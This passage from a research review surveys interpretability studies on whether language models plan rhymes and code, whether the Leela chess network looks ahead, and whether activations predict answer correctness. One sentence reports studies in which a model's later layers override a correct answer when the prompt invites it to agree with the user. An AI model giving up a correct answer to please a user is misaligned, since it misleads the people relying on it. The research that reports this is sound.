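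These changes meet the first half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, since the representation affects a word several tokens later. The second half requires the earlier words to suit the new rhyme. Suppose steering changes the ending from "laid" to a rhyme for "night". Hanna and Ameisen remove the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then have the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for the new ending, it should produce that rhyme more often after the steered line than after the original.

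The model reached the new rhyme about as often from the original line as from the steered one. With steering turned off, it still reached the original rhyme from the steered line nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% from the original line. That gap could mean that the steered line suits the original rhyme less well. But Hanna and Ameisen had selected couplets in which the model's original line ended in a correct rhyme, which inflates the figure for the original line. They conclude that the models plan forward but show no strong backward planning, though the results for the larger models lean slightly toward it.

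The researchers did find signs of planning over a few words. In a minority of the 14B model's couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features in unrelated children's stories, the model sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

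### Completing the line without its partner

Maar and colleagues tested the words before the rhyme in a different way and got a more positive result. Their method is easiest to follow on one couplet. Given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B continues with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then give the model what remains:

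"And stood for years, enduring every"

Nothing in this prompt indicates that the next word should rhyme with "brick". Maar and colleagues measure successful backward planning by checking whether the model still writes "trick", or another word with that sound, more often than chance. If it does, the words it chose earlier must have made such a word more likely.

They then steer the model from "-ick" to "-ain" while it writes the second line. It now favours "sun and rain" after "enduring". The shortened prompt becomes "And stood for years, enduring sun and", which leads easily to "rain". The steering has changed the middle of the line in a way that helps produce the new ending.

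They repeated this with ten rhyme sounds, generating 1,000 couplets for each sound or pair of sounds. Without steering, all 23 models produced the right sound more often than chance. With steering, each model produced the new sound about as often as it normally produced its own rhymes, so the words before the ending usually changed to suit it.

For the unsteered result, Maar and colleagues estimate chance by counting how often the shortened lines produce one of the other rhyme sounds, which doesn't account for the poem's subject. A first line about a dark forest ending in "night" may lead to a second line about lamps or the moon, which would make "light" more likely even if the model had ignored the rhyme. The steered result is less open to this objection because the first line still ends in the old sound. But a vector made from lines ending in "rain" and "pain" could also carry some of those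 lines' meaning. Averaging over many lines reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The test also doesn't show when the preparation began. A model that finds the rhyme just before it writes "sun and" would pass. The version of Qwen-3 that Hanna and Ameisen describe would also pass in the minority of cases where it sets up a phrase such as "in the night".

### Following the rhyme through Gemma

Maar and colleagues traced how Gemma2 9B carries the rhyme from the first line to the second. They steered the model at the line break, in layer 27, and found two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, that seemed to account for most of the steering's effect. To check, they ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from the steered run.

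For the brick couplet, the model's preference for "sun" over "every" after "enduring", measured as the difference between the two words' scores, was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. Changing only the two heads raised it to 4.61, which is 89% of the increase from steering. In four couplets, the two heads accounted for between 59% and 93% of the effect.

The heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line, but their output affects the next word only at certain positions, usually late in the line. This resembles Qwen-3, which retrieves the rhyme as it nears the end of the line. At the position before "sun and rain", the rhyme can still affect the phrase leading up to it, but it is much too late to plan the whole line. Gemma2 9B used different heads for questions with "a" or "an", so it doesn't seem to have one circuit for all its plans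 either.

Ma and Rui looked for where the rhyme is stored in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on couplets to predict the second rhyme word from activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model writes it. These probes did far better than probes that predicted eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, so the activations at the line break held information about the rhyme because the text was a couplet, not because activations generally reveal words that far ahead.

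The probes were also much more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the second line, at least in the biggest models. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In the smaller Qwen and Llama models, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched activations between couplets. In one pair of prompts, the first line ends in "fright" or "fear", and the second line begins "and hoped that". One successful patch from the "fear" prompt made the model continue the "fright" prompt with "someone would appear".

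In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33 (the 63% given earlier). The rhyme information seems to move from the last word to the line break. No other model showed this pattern. Even when Ma and Rui replaced every layer at the line break, the new rhyme appeared in at most 7% of samples in the other 13 models, compared with 67% in Gemma-3-27B. They repeated the test on the largest model in each family, using steering vectors like those of Maar and colleagues, and again only Gemma-3-27B responded at the line break.

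Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of this information. Ma and Rui found them by ranking heads on how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Changing any single head had no measurable effect, and changing the top three had almost none, but changing the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

That test could include information from elsewhere in the first line, so they ran a stricter one. They changed only the rhyme word in one run of the model, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an unchanged run. The new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing the entire activation. Sets of randomly chosen heads had no effect.

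These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is probably large enough to persist with more pairs.

### A plan or only a cue

In most of these models, researchers can change the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line, which is also the cue for the rhyme. If steering at "brick" makes the model process it as a word ending in "-ain", the next line should end in an "-ain" rhyme whether the model selects the rhyming word immediately or only at the end of that line.

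The layers where the intervention works support this interpretation. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word was usually most effective in the lower layers, where the activation still largely reflects the word itself. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, replacing "dark" with "night" at the lowest layer leads Gemma-3-27B, or a smaller model in the same family, to end the couplet with "light". Like the patch from "Ohio" to "Texas", this amounts to editing the prompt, so it isn't evidence that the model had already selected an ending for the second line.

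The line break is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not after the second line, which completes the couplet. If attention automatically copied the rhyme to every line break, the feature should have been active at both. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature wasn't noticeably active at the line break, which fits with steering failing there.

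Even at the line break, the stored information may be closer to "rhymes with night" than to a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the second line to end in "light" instead of "night", or the reverse, but this changed the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Changing the rhyme sound was much easier. By contrast, the Claude experiments involved features for particular words, such as "rabbit" and "habit".

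A sound can still be a goal, since the line has to end on it and many words would not fit. If the sound makes the model write "sun and" so that "rain" can follow, it meets the main requirement of claim 3 even though it is also a cue. So the doubt about steering at the first rhyme word weakens the case that the model has chosen an ending early, but it doesn't undermine the regeneration test, which is based on the words the model wrote before the ending.

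### Why the couplet studies seem to disagree

The three studies differ in where they intervene and in what they ask of the second line:

| Study | Models | Where the researchers intervened | Test of the second line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | Does the steered line lead to the new rhyme more often than the original line? | No clear difference |
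| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from three families | Last word of the first line or the line break | Does the second line lead to the rhyme when the first line is missing? | Yes, more often than chance |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models from three families | Last word of the first line or the line break | Does it end in the new rhyme? | Nearly always depends on the last word; on the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |

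Hanna and Ameisen and Maar and colleagues both studied Qwen-3, so the choice of models can't be the main reason their findings disagree. Their tests of backward planning differ more. Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in place and keep steering the model towards the new rhyme. This pushes the model strongly towards that rhyme whatever words are in the middle of the line, so a small contribution from those words could be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so the middle words are the only source of information about the rhyme. Their test is more sensitive, but a model can pass it with very little preparation.

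The interventions also differ in strength. Hanna and Ameisen identify rhyme features with a rule that misses many of them, and their steering produces the new rhyme only about 40% of the time. Maar and colleagues replace the average effect of an entire rhyme sound and choose the best place to intervene in each model. A weak intervention might change the last word without changing enough of the line before it.

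The results are compatible if most open models start preparing for a rhyme only a few words before it. Preparing that late would make the rhyme more likely in the regeneration test but leave most of the line unaffected. It would also fit the late influence of the two heads in Gemma2 9B and the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. This is a guess, because neither study measured how many words before the rhyme the preparation typically begins and whether those words favour the rhyme.

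Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, and their prompts supplied the first words of the second line, so their results don't contradict either study on this point. Their results on the line break agree closely with those of Maar and colleagues, who found that steering there worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Among the models Ma and Rui examined, only Gemma3 27B has this property, but they didn't test Gemma2.

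These findings have less independent confirmation than you would expect from the number of papers. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* describes the same tests and findings as Hanna and Ameisen in nearly the same words, and seems to be an earlier version of their work. Ma and Rui's steering experiment is closer to a replication, since it applies Maar and colleagues' method to new couplets and finds the same difference between models.

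### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues applied their test for planning to Gemma-2-2B, using the carrot couplet and short programming tasks. For the couplet, the instruction-tuned model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of its features passed the test. Some represented sounds such as "et" and others represented compulsion (as in "had to grab"), and they seemed to combine only at the last word to produce "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had originally expected this kind of improvisation from Claude.

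The test may be too strict for verse, however, because Nainani and colleagues consider a feature as a plan only if it promotes a particular future word. If Gemma-2-2B stores only a rhyme sound, as the experiments with "night" and "light" suggest for its larger relatives, its sound features could influence the line without meeting this requirement. The result, which comes from a single couplet, is good evidence that the model hadn't chosen "habit" in advance, but weaker evidence that the rhyme had no early influence.

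Code gave more positive results. Among 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve, the researchers found clear evidence of planning in 13 and of improvisation in 11, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one task, the program has to form the largest number from a list of digits. The model begins its code with "digits" because a feature for "sort" is already active, then sorts the list. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with "max_num" instead, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests.

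In another task, the model writes a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "2" before the opening bracket, the model instead wrote a recursive program that gave wrong answers. They trace this plan back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the instructions, but it is hard to see how a first layer could have worked out that the formula needs a 2. They acknowledge that some features that pass their test respond to several unrelated things, and that only one of the ten tokens such a feature most promotes appears later in the text. Suppressing such a feature could disrupt the program even if the feature doesn't represent a plan for it.

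The base model, which has had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often had plans too, but they could be wrong. In the tetrahedral task, features for both "2" and a minus sign were active, and the minus sign led the model to an incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans more than it creates the ability to plan. The sample is small, though, and it includes only tasks that the tuned model had already solved, so the base model could at best match it.

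As with "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude, nothing here suggests that the model compared where its two candidates would lead.

### What size changes

Larger models do better on nearly all these measures. Qwen-3 models use "an" reliably from 14B, and Maar and colleagues found that measures of rhyme planning generally rise with size in every model family they tested. But it's risky to predict from size alone how an untested model handles a rhyme, because Gemma2 9B uses the line break, while the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't.

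Rhyming ability also complicates the comparison. A small model that often fails to rhyme will score badly on the regeneration test even if it prepares well for the rhymes it does find. Maar and colleagues found that all their measures of planning rose with rhyming accuracy. When they looked only at couplets that a model could rhyme reliably, some of these correlations weakened, and preparing earlier in the line didn't necessarily go with better rhymes. Sometimes the model produced a suitable rhyme before the line had reached its natural end.

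The effect of instruction tuning is also mixed. In the study by Maar and colleagues, the tuned models rhymed better and scored higher on planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while the tuned models were much better at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, because sentences that define a profession resemble ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of arithmetic.

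They suggest that models learn to plan late because planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the coming word and also learn, separately for each kind of task, which earlier words should change to suit it. It learns easier ways of reducing prediction error first, and teacher forcing may further weaken the incentive to plan. On this account, a model learns to plan for "an" before rhymes because the article affects its training loss more. This fits the results in Qwen-3, but nobody has tested it by training models of the same size on texts that differ in how much planning helps prediction.

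## A chess network that looks ahead

Claim 4 requires a model to choose between endings by comparing where each one leads, and the couplet and code experiments did not show this. Chess is a better test because a good move can look bad until the player works out what follows it. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of such comparison in Leela Chess Zero ("Leela"), an open-source chess engine.

The full engine combines a neural network with a search program that tries out lines of play. The network suggests moves to explore and estimates who will win from the resulting positions. Jenner and colleagues left out the search program and studied only the policy network, which takes one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single forward pass. On the chess site Lichess, a bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller network has reached ratings above 2600, far above most amateurs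 but below the best human players.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own residual stream, and attention runs in both directions between squares. Unlike Othello-GPT, Leela receives the position directly. It scores a move using only the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve, so they looked for it there.

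### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

Players can often find a good move without calculating, so the researchers wanted positions where simple rules would probably fail. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a record of the best line for both sides. They use "move" for one turn by one player, so the first and third moves belong to the player and the second is the opponent's reply. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

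- A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of the player's moves a probability above 10%.
- Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. This selection makes look-ahead easier to find, but it makes the results a poor guide to how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. It also favours sacrifices, with the opponent's reply landing on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones.

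In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Someone who considered only the first two moves would think White had given away a knight.

### Patching the squares of future moves

If Leela looks ahead in this puzzle, its activation at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered copy of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose alterations that stopped Leela from playing the winning move but hardly affected the weak network, because such changes probably matter for reasons that simple rules don't capture. Then they ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activation at one square, in one layer, with the activation from the altered position.

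In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6. Patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, where little else differs between the two runs. In the middle layers, patching h4 had a large effect. In the late layers, patching g6 had the largest effect, and this is the square where the network reads off the score for the knight move.

The other puzzles showed the same pattern on average. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's target and the altered square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

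The square of the opponent's reply was not important in this way, even when it differed from the other two. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. The result still leaves some doubt about whether Leela looks ahead, because looking ahead normally requires considering the reply. Leela might instead have learned that a knight on g6 and a rook that can reach h4 form a winning pattern, without representing the capture in between.

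### Attention from a later move to the present one

The researchers then patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12, known as L12H12, had by far the largest effect. It often attends from the first move's target square to the third move's, which would carry information from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time".

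To test the connection, they set that single attention weight to zero. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, though not in most. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so it is remarkable that zeroing just one had such a large effect in any puzzle.

Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after a future move. The researchers found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. A rook head, for example, could connect h4 to the squares a rook there would attack, although the rook is still on d4. They took only the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from that move's target square. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still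 represent the move itself.

In 60% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square, had little effect. The test used only puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, so the network had further consequences to compute. This is the study's most direct evidence that Leela uses the consequences of a future move, though these heads probably have simpler uses too.

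### Reading the third move

Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, it estimates the probability that the third move will land on each square $y$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

Here $h_y$ is the activation at square $y$, and the probe learns $U$, $V$ and $c$. After layer 12, the probe found the third move's target square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. A second probe predicts which square the piece moves from.

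The probe's 92% accuracy is partly due to the choice of puzzles, because the lines are nearly forced and Leela had solved all of them. The probe might also be predicting the third move from facts about the current position, as in the example of counting in twos. A network with random weights would not have computed those facts, so it isn't a strong enough baseline to rule this out, and the interventions are better evidence that Leela looks ahead.

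All the effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing the rest of the head. The mechanism Jenner and colleagues describe therefore applies mainly to sacrifices and exchanges.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network on longer lines. Patching the fifth move's target square affected Leela's first move in most types of five-move puzzle. A probe predicted the seventh move's target square only somewhat better than chance, so the seventh move is probably near the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

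L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move. It responds most strongly when two moves in a row land on the same square and the next lands elsewhere, as when a knight moves to g6, a pawn takes it and the rook goes to h4. If this pattern comes at moves three, four and five, the head carries back information from the fifth move as it otherwise does from the third. Leela therefore seems to have a mechanism that it can apply at different points in a line, instead of a separate rule for each.

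Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares lines. Cruz examined this with 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Each move had its own follow-up. He altered the position in ways that left both lines available, then patched the target square of one move's follow-up. This often made Leela more likely to play the other first move, whichever follow-up he patched.

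This comes close to the test that claim 4 requires, because it changes the information about where one first move leads but leaves both moves available. If Leela rated the first moves only by their immediate merits, the follow-up squares should have mattered much less. But the effects were smaller than in the puzzles with a single line, and a patched square may hold information about more than the follow-up.

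Leela may compare moves very simply, by scoring each one separately and letting the final softmax favour the highest score. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found evidence for this in a newer Leela network. They used transcoders, and a similar tool for attention, to find the 100 features that most affected each of the network's top two moves. Only 7% of the features in the two sets combined belonged to both, or 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. Scoring moves separately still meets claim 4 if each score reflects where the move leads.

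The researchers also traced a position where White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. A feature for squares that the opponent's rook defends was inactive at h7. When they activated it there, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. The network's choice therefore depends on whether Black could recapture, though the network could compute this from the current board.

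### How the preferred move changes from layer to layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* which move the original network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. They adapted the logit lens to Leela by cancelling the contributions of all later layers and converting what remained into move probabilities.

In one puzzle, checkmate in two begins with a knight sacrifice. Before the first layer, the network favours queen moves. The early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours checks and layer 12 favours a quiet rook move. The sacrifice ranks first only in the final output. None of the earlier top choices wins, but each reflects a recognisable rule of thumb.

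Playing strength grows unevenly too. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 after layer 5. It then climbed slowly to 1,117 after layer 11 and jumped to 2,268 for the complete network. This jump comes at about the depth where L12H12 moves information to the first move's square, but the tournament doesn't show that look-ahead caused the jump.

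Sandmann and colleagues also found thousands of what they call "forgotten puzzles", which Leela solves in a middle layer but gets wrong in its output. They selected 8,648 of these much as Jenner and colleagues had selected theirs. Patching, zeroing L12H12's connection and probing gave results similar to those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. In one checkmate in two, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead still supported the right move, but not strongly enough for the network to choose it.

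The researchers attribute these failures to a learned preference for safe play. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the correct line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. When they steered layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The training objective doesn't explain the failures, because the search that provides Leela's training targets would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move.

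The steering result is better evidence for the account of safe play than for look-ahead. On a broader set of puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward attacking moves, so steering the network towards attack in general could produce correct answers without restoring anything it had calculated. The experiments on L12H12 don't have this weakness, and they suggest that a network can compute a good consequence and still choose another move.

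### Search as a trained reflex

Another interpretation is that Leela chooses good moves without looking ahead. An earlier Leela network and the search program together produced its training data, and it learned to give similar answers in one pass. On this view, the search program weighed the consequences during training, and the finished network only recognises positions where certain moves tend to work.

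Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, show how strong a network trained this way can be. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. During play, a simple program uses the network to rate each legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without exploring any lines of play.

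This system reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other bots. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as DeepMind's AlphaZero did using search (95.6%). Memorised positions can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer.

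Such a network could solve the knight puzzle without representing any later move. It might have learned that a knight sacrifice near a trapped king tends to win when a rook can reach an open line, and it could recognise that pattern on the current board. The rating would reflect consequences that Stockfish worked out during training.

But a network trained on the results of search could learn more than a reflex, since looking a few moves ahead could also reduce its error. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network of Ruoss and colleagues may look ahead too, since it is similar to Leela in design and strength. We can't tell from a network's playing strength whether it looks ahead, because a good enough reflex and a short internal search would often choose the same move.

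### Evidence that separates reflex from look-ahead

Patching the third move's square is not decisive evidence of look-ahead by itself, because changing the activation at h4 would also disturb a reflex triggered by a rook being able to reach h4. The piece-movement heads are harder to explain as a reflex, because the network seems to use what a piece could do from a square where it doesn't yet stand. Cruz's finding that L12H12 does the same job at different points in a line is also harder to explain this way, because a large collection of separate patterns would not need to share a head.

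If each further move in a line takes some layers to compute, extra layers should allow longer look-ahead. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. This is mild evidence against a long search that runs from layer to layer, but the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which could have cancelled the benefit of depth.

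Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, which imitates human players and takes a playing strength as part of its input. When he raised this setting from 700 to 2500, the attention heads that mattered most to a move tended to lie in deeper layers. This shift was larger for checkmating moves than for the best other move, by about the same amount for checkmate in one, two or three moves (0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers). If the higher setting made the network calculate further ahead, the difference should have been greater for longer checkmates. However, the test measures how the depth changes with the setting, not how many layers the network needs for each checkmate.

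Unfamiliar positions should also help distinguish look-ahead from habit, because look-ahead that follows the rules of chess should carry over to them better than habits from ordinary games. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025) trained a network like that of Ruoss and colleagues but excluded certain kinds of position from the training data, such as those with three white queens. On puzzles with the excluded kinds of position, the network chose Stockfish's best move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles.

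On invented boards with up to fifteen white knights, its moves were legal 90.2% of the time, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) similarly reports that Ruoss and colleagues' network falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces.

These failures fit the reflex reading, though they don't exclude look-ahead. A network that looks ahead must still judge the positions it reaches, and it may judge strange boards badly even if the look-ahead works. The tests also used different networks from the one Jenner and colleagues examined. In Leela itself, the evidence favours a short look-ahead in sharp positions, alongside many learned rules of thumb. Cruz is more cautious and says he can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

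### From chess to text

Jenner and colleagues say their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models. The biggest difference is that Leela learned to match the results of searches that had already compared many lines of play from each position. Next-token training gives a language model only the word someone wrote, not the alternatives they rejected or how good those would have been.

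Chess also has exact rules, so a move leads to one known position, whereas a sentence can lead to many different replies. Because the goal is to win, every line of play can be scored on the same scale. Leela's layout helps too, since the network can store information about a future move at that move's squares on the current board, while a language model has no equivalent place for a sentence it hasn't written.

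Still, text contains the results of human deliberation, including records of chess games. Ruoss and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI language model, the game so far as text. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles, more than AlphaZero's policy network without search (56.1%). Training on text can therefore produce moves that normally call for foresight, but a puzzle score doesn't show whether the model found them by looking ahead or by reflex. Litman cites Karvonen's work on a small model that was trained only on written lists of moves. The model represents the current board and uses that representation, which supports claim 1 but doesn't show look-ahead.

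Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of language models that offer a closer parallel to the forgotten puzzles. Researchers could read the correct answer from a model's middle layers, but later layers overrode it after the prompt gave false examples or invited the model to agree with the user. These studies don't show whether the model found the answer by look-ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues also compare Leela's training with reinforcement learning in reasoning models, which write many chains of thought and learn from those that reach a correct answer. Such training would reward look-ahead more directly than next-token training does, but it works most easily where a program can check the answer. Most conversations have no such check, so a model that compared possible replies would need its own estimate of how well each would turn out.

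## Estimates of how an answer will turn out

Researchers have found signals in language models' activations that resemble estimates of how well an answer will turn out. A model with such an estimate might predict that its answer will be wrong and give that answer anyway. It might react to the prediction, perhaps by writing "I don't know". Or it might choose between two possible sentences based on which one it predicts will have the better result. Only this last case would satisfy claim 4.

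### Predicting a correct answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model can predict whether its own answer is correct when prompted to judge it, according to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026). Kadavath and colleagues also used a probe, but Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues point out in *No Answer Needed* (2025) that they used it on proprietary models and did not release their code. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues ran a similar test on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

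Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues saved the activation at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. Let $\mu_{\text{true}}$ be the average activation before right answers and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ the average before wrong ones. The difference, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$, gives a direction, and a new question with activation $h$ gets the score

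$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. They computed $w$ from trivia questions and then tried it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the text of the same trivia questions and also asked each model to state its confidence.

The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models. AUROC is the chance that a question the model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

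| Questions | Activations | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The text classifier was slightly better on trivia for five of the six models but usually much worse on new subjects. The activations therefore seem to contain information about what the model knows that the wording alone doesn't. That information may be simpler than a forecast, though. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Darwin and Einstein had the highest scores. If an activation encodes how familiar a name is, a probe can predict success from that alone. The same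 doubt applies to the probe that Dong and colleagues trained to predict correct answers.

Activations do hold such information about maths, but a direction learned from trivia doesn't transfer to GSM8K. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes on maths problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used the words of the problem. On coding problems, the text classifier came closer to the probe for one Qwen model (0.86 against 0.91) and scored slightly higher than the probe for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

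Some problems are hard for everyone, so Lugoloobi and colleagues also used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes predicted these ratings (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) more accurately than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). But a probe trained on the model's results predicted the model's failures better than the ratings did, so the activations carry some information specific to the model.

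Longer reasoning made success harder to predict with a linear probe. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, was switched from low to high effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Perhaps success depended more on reasoning that the model had yet to write. But a more flexible probe still scored 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may have remained in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

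### Two answers to the same question

A probe that scores only the question gives the same estimate for every possible answer, but to choose between answers, a model needs an estimate that differs between them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) offers a test of this with Ouro, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. The researchers read activations partway through Ouro's answers to multiple-choice questions, before the text had stated an option.

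The activations predicted correctness across questions better than a text classifier did, by 0.131 in a check that excluded 15 answers in an unusual format. Among different answers to the same question, the advantage fell to 0.044, with a confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.124. Most of the signal therefore seems to be about the question, and the study can't establish that the activations add anything about the particular answer.

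Another probe, trained to predict which option an answer would give, supports the same conclusion. On 155 answers that turned out wrong, it picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option Ouro gave 17.4% of the time. Most of Ouro's answers were right, so the probe may have learned to detect which option the question supports. In pairs of answers that ended in different options, it matched each answer's option 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

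### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Reinforcement learning has a formal version of the estimate a model would need while writing. The value of a partial answer $s_t$ is its chance of ending in a correct one:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,r(s_T) \mid s_t\,]$$

Here $s_T$ is the finished answer and $r$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. When the model writes a further step, the value may rise or fall. The change is the temporal-difference error,

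$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Dopamine neurons in animals carry a similar signal, a reward-prediction error. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, borrow the name for coordinates of the activation that predict $\delta_t$, and call those that predict $V$ "value neurons".

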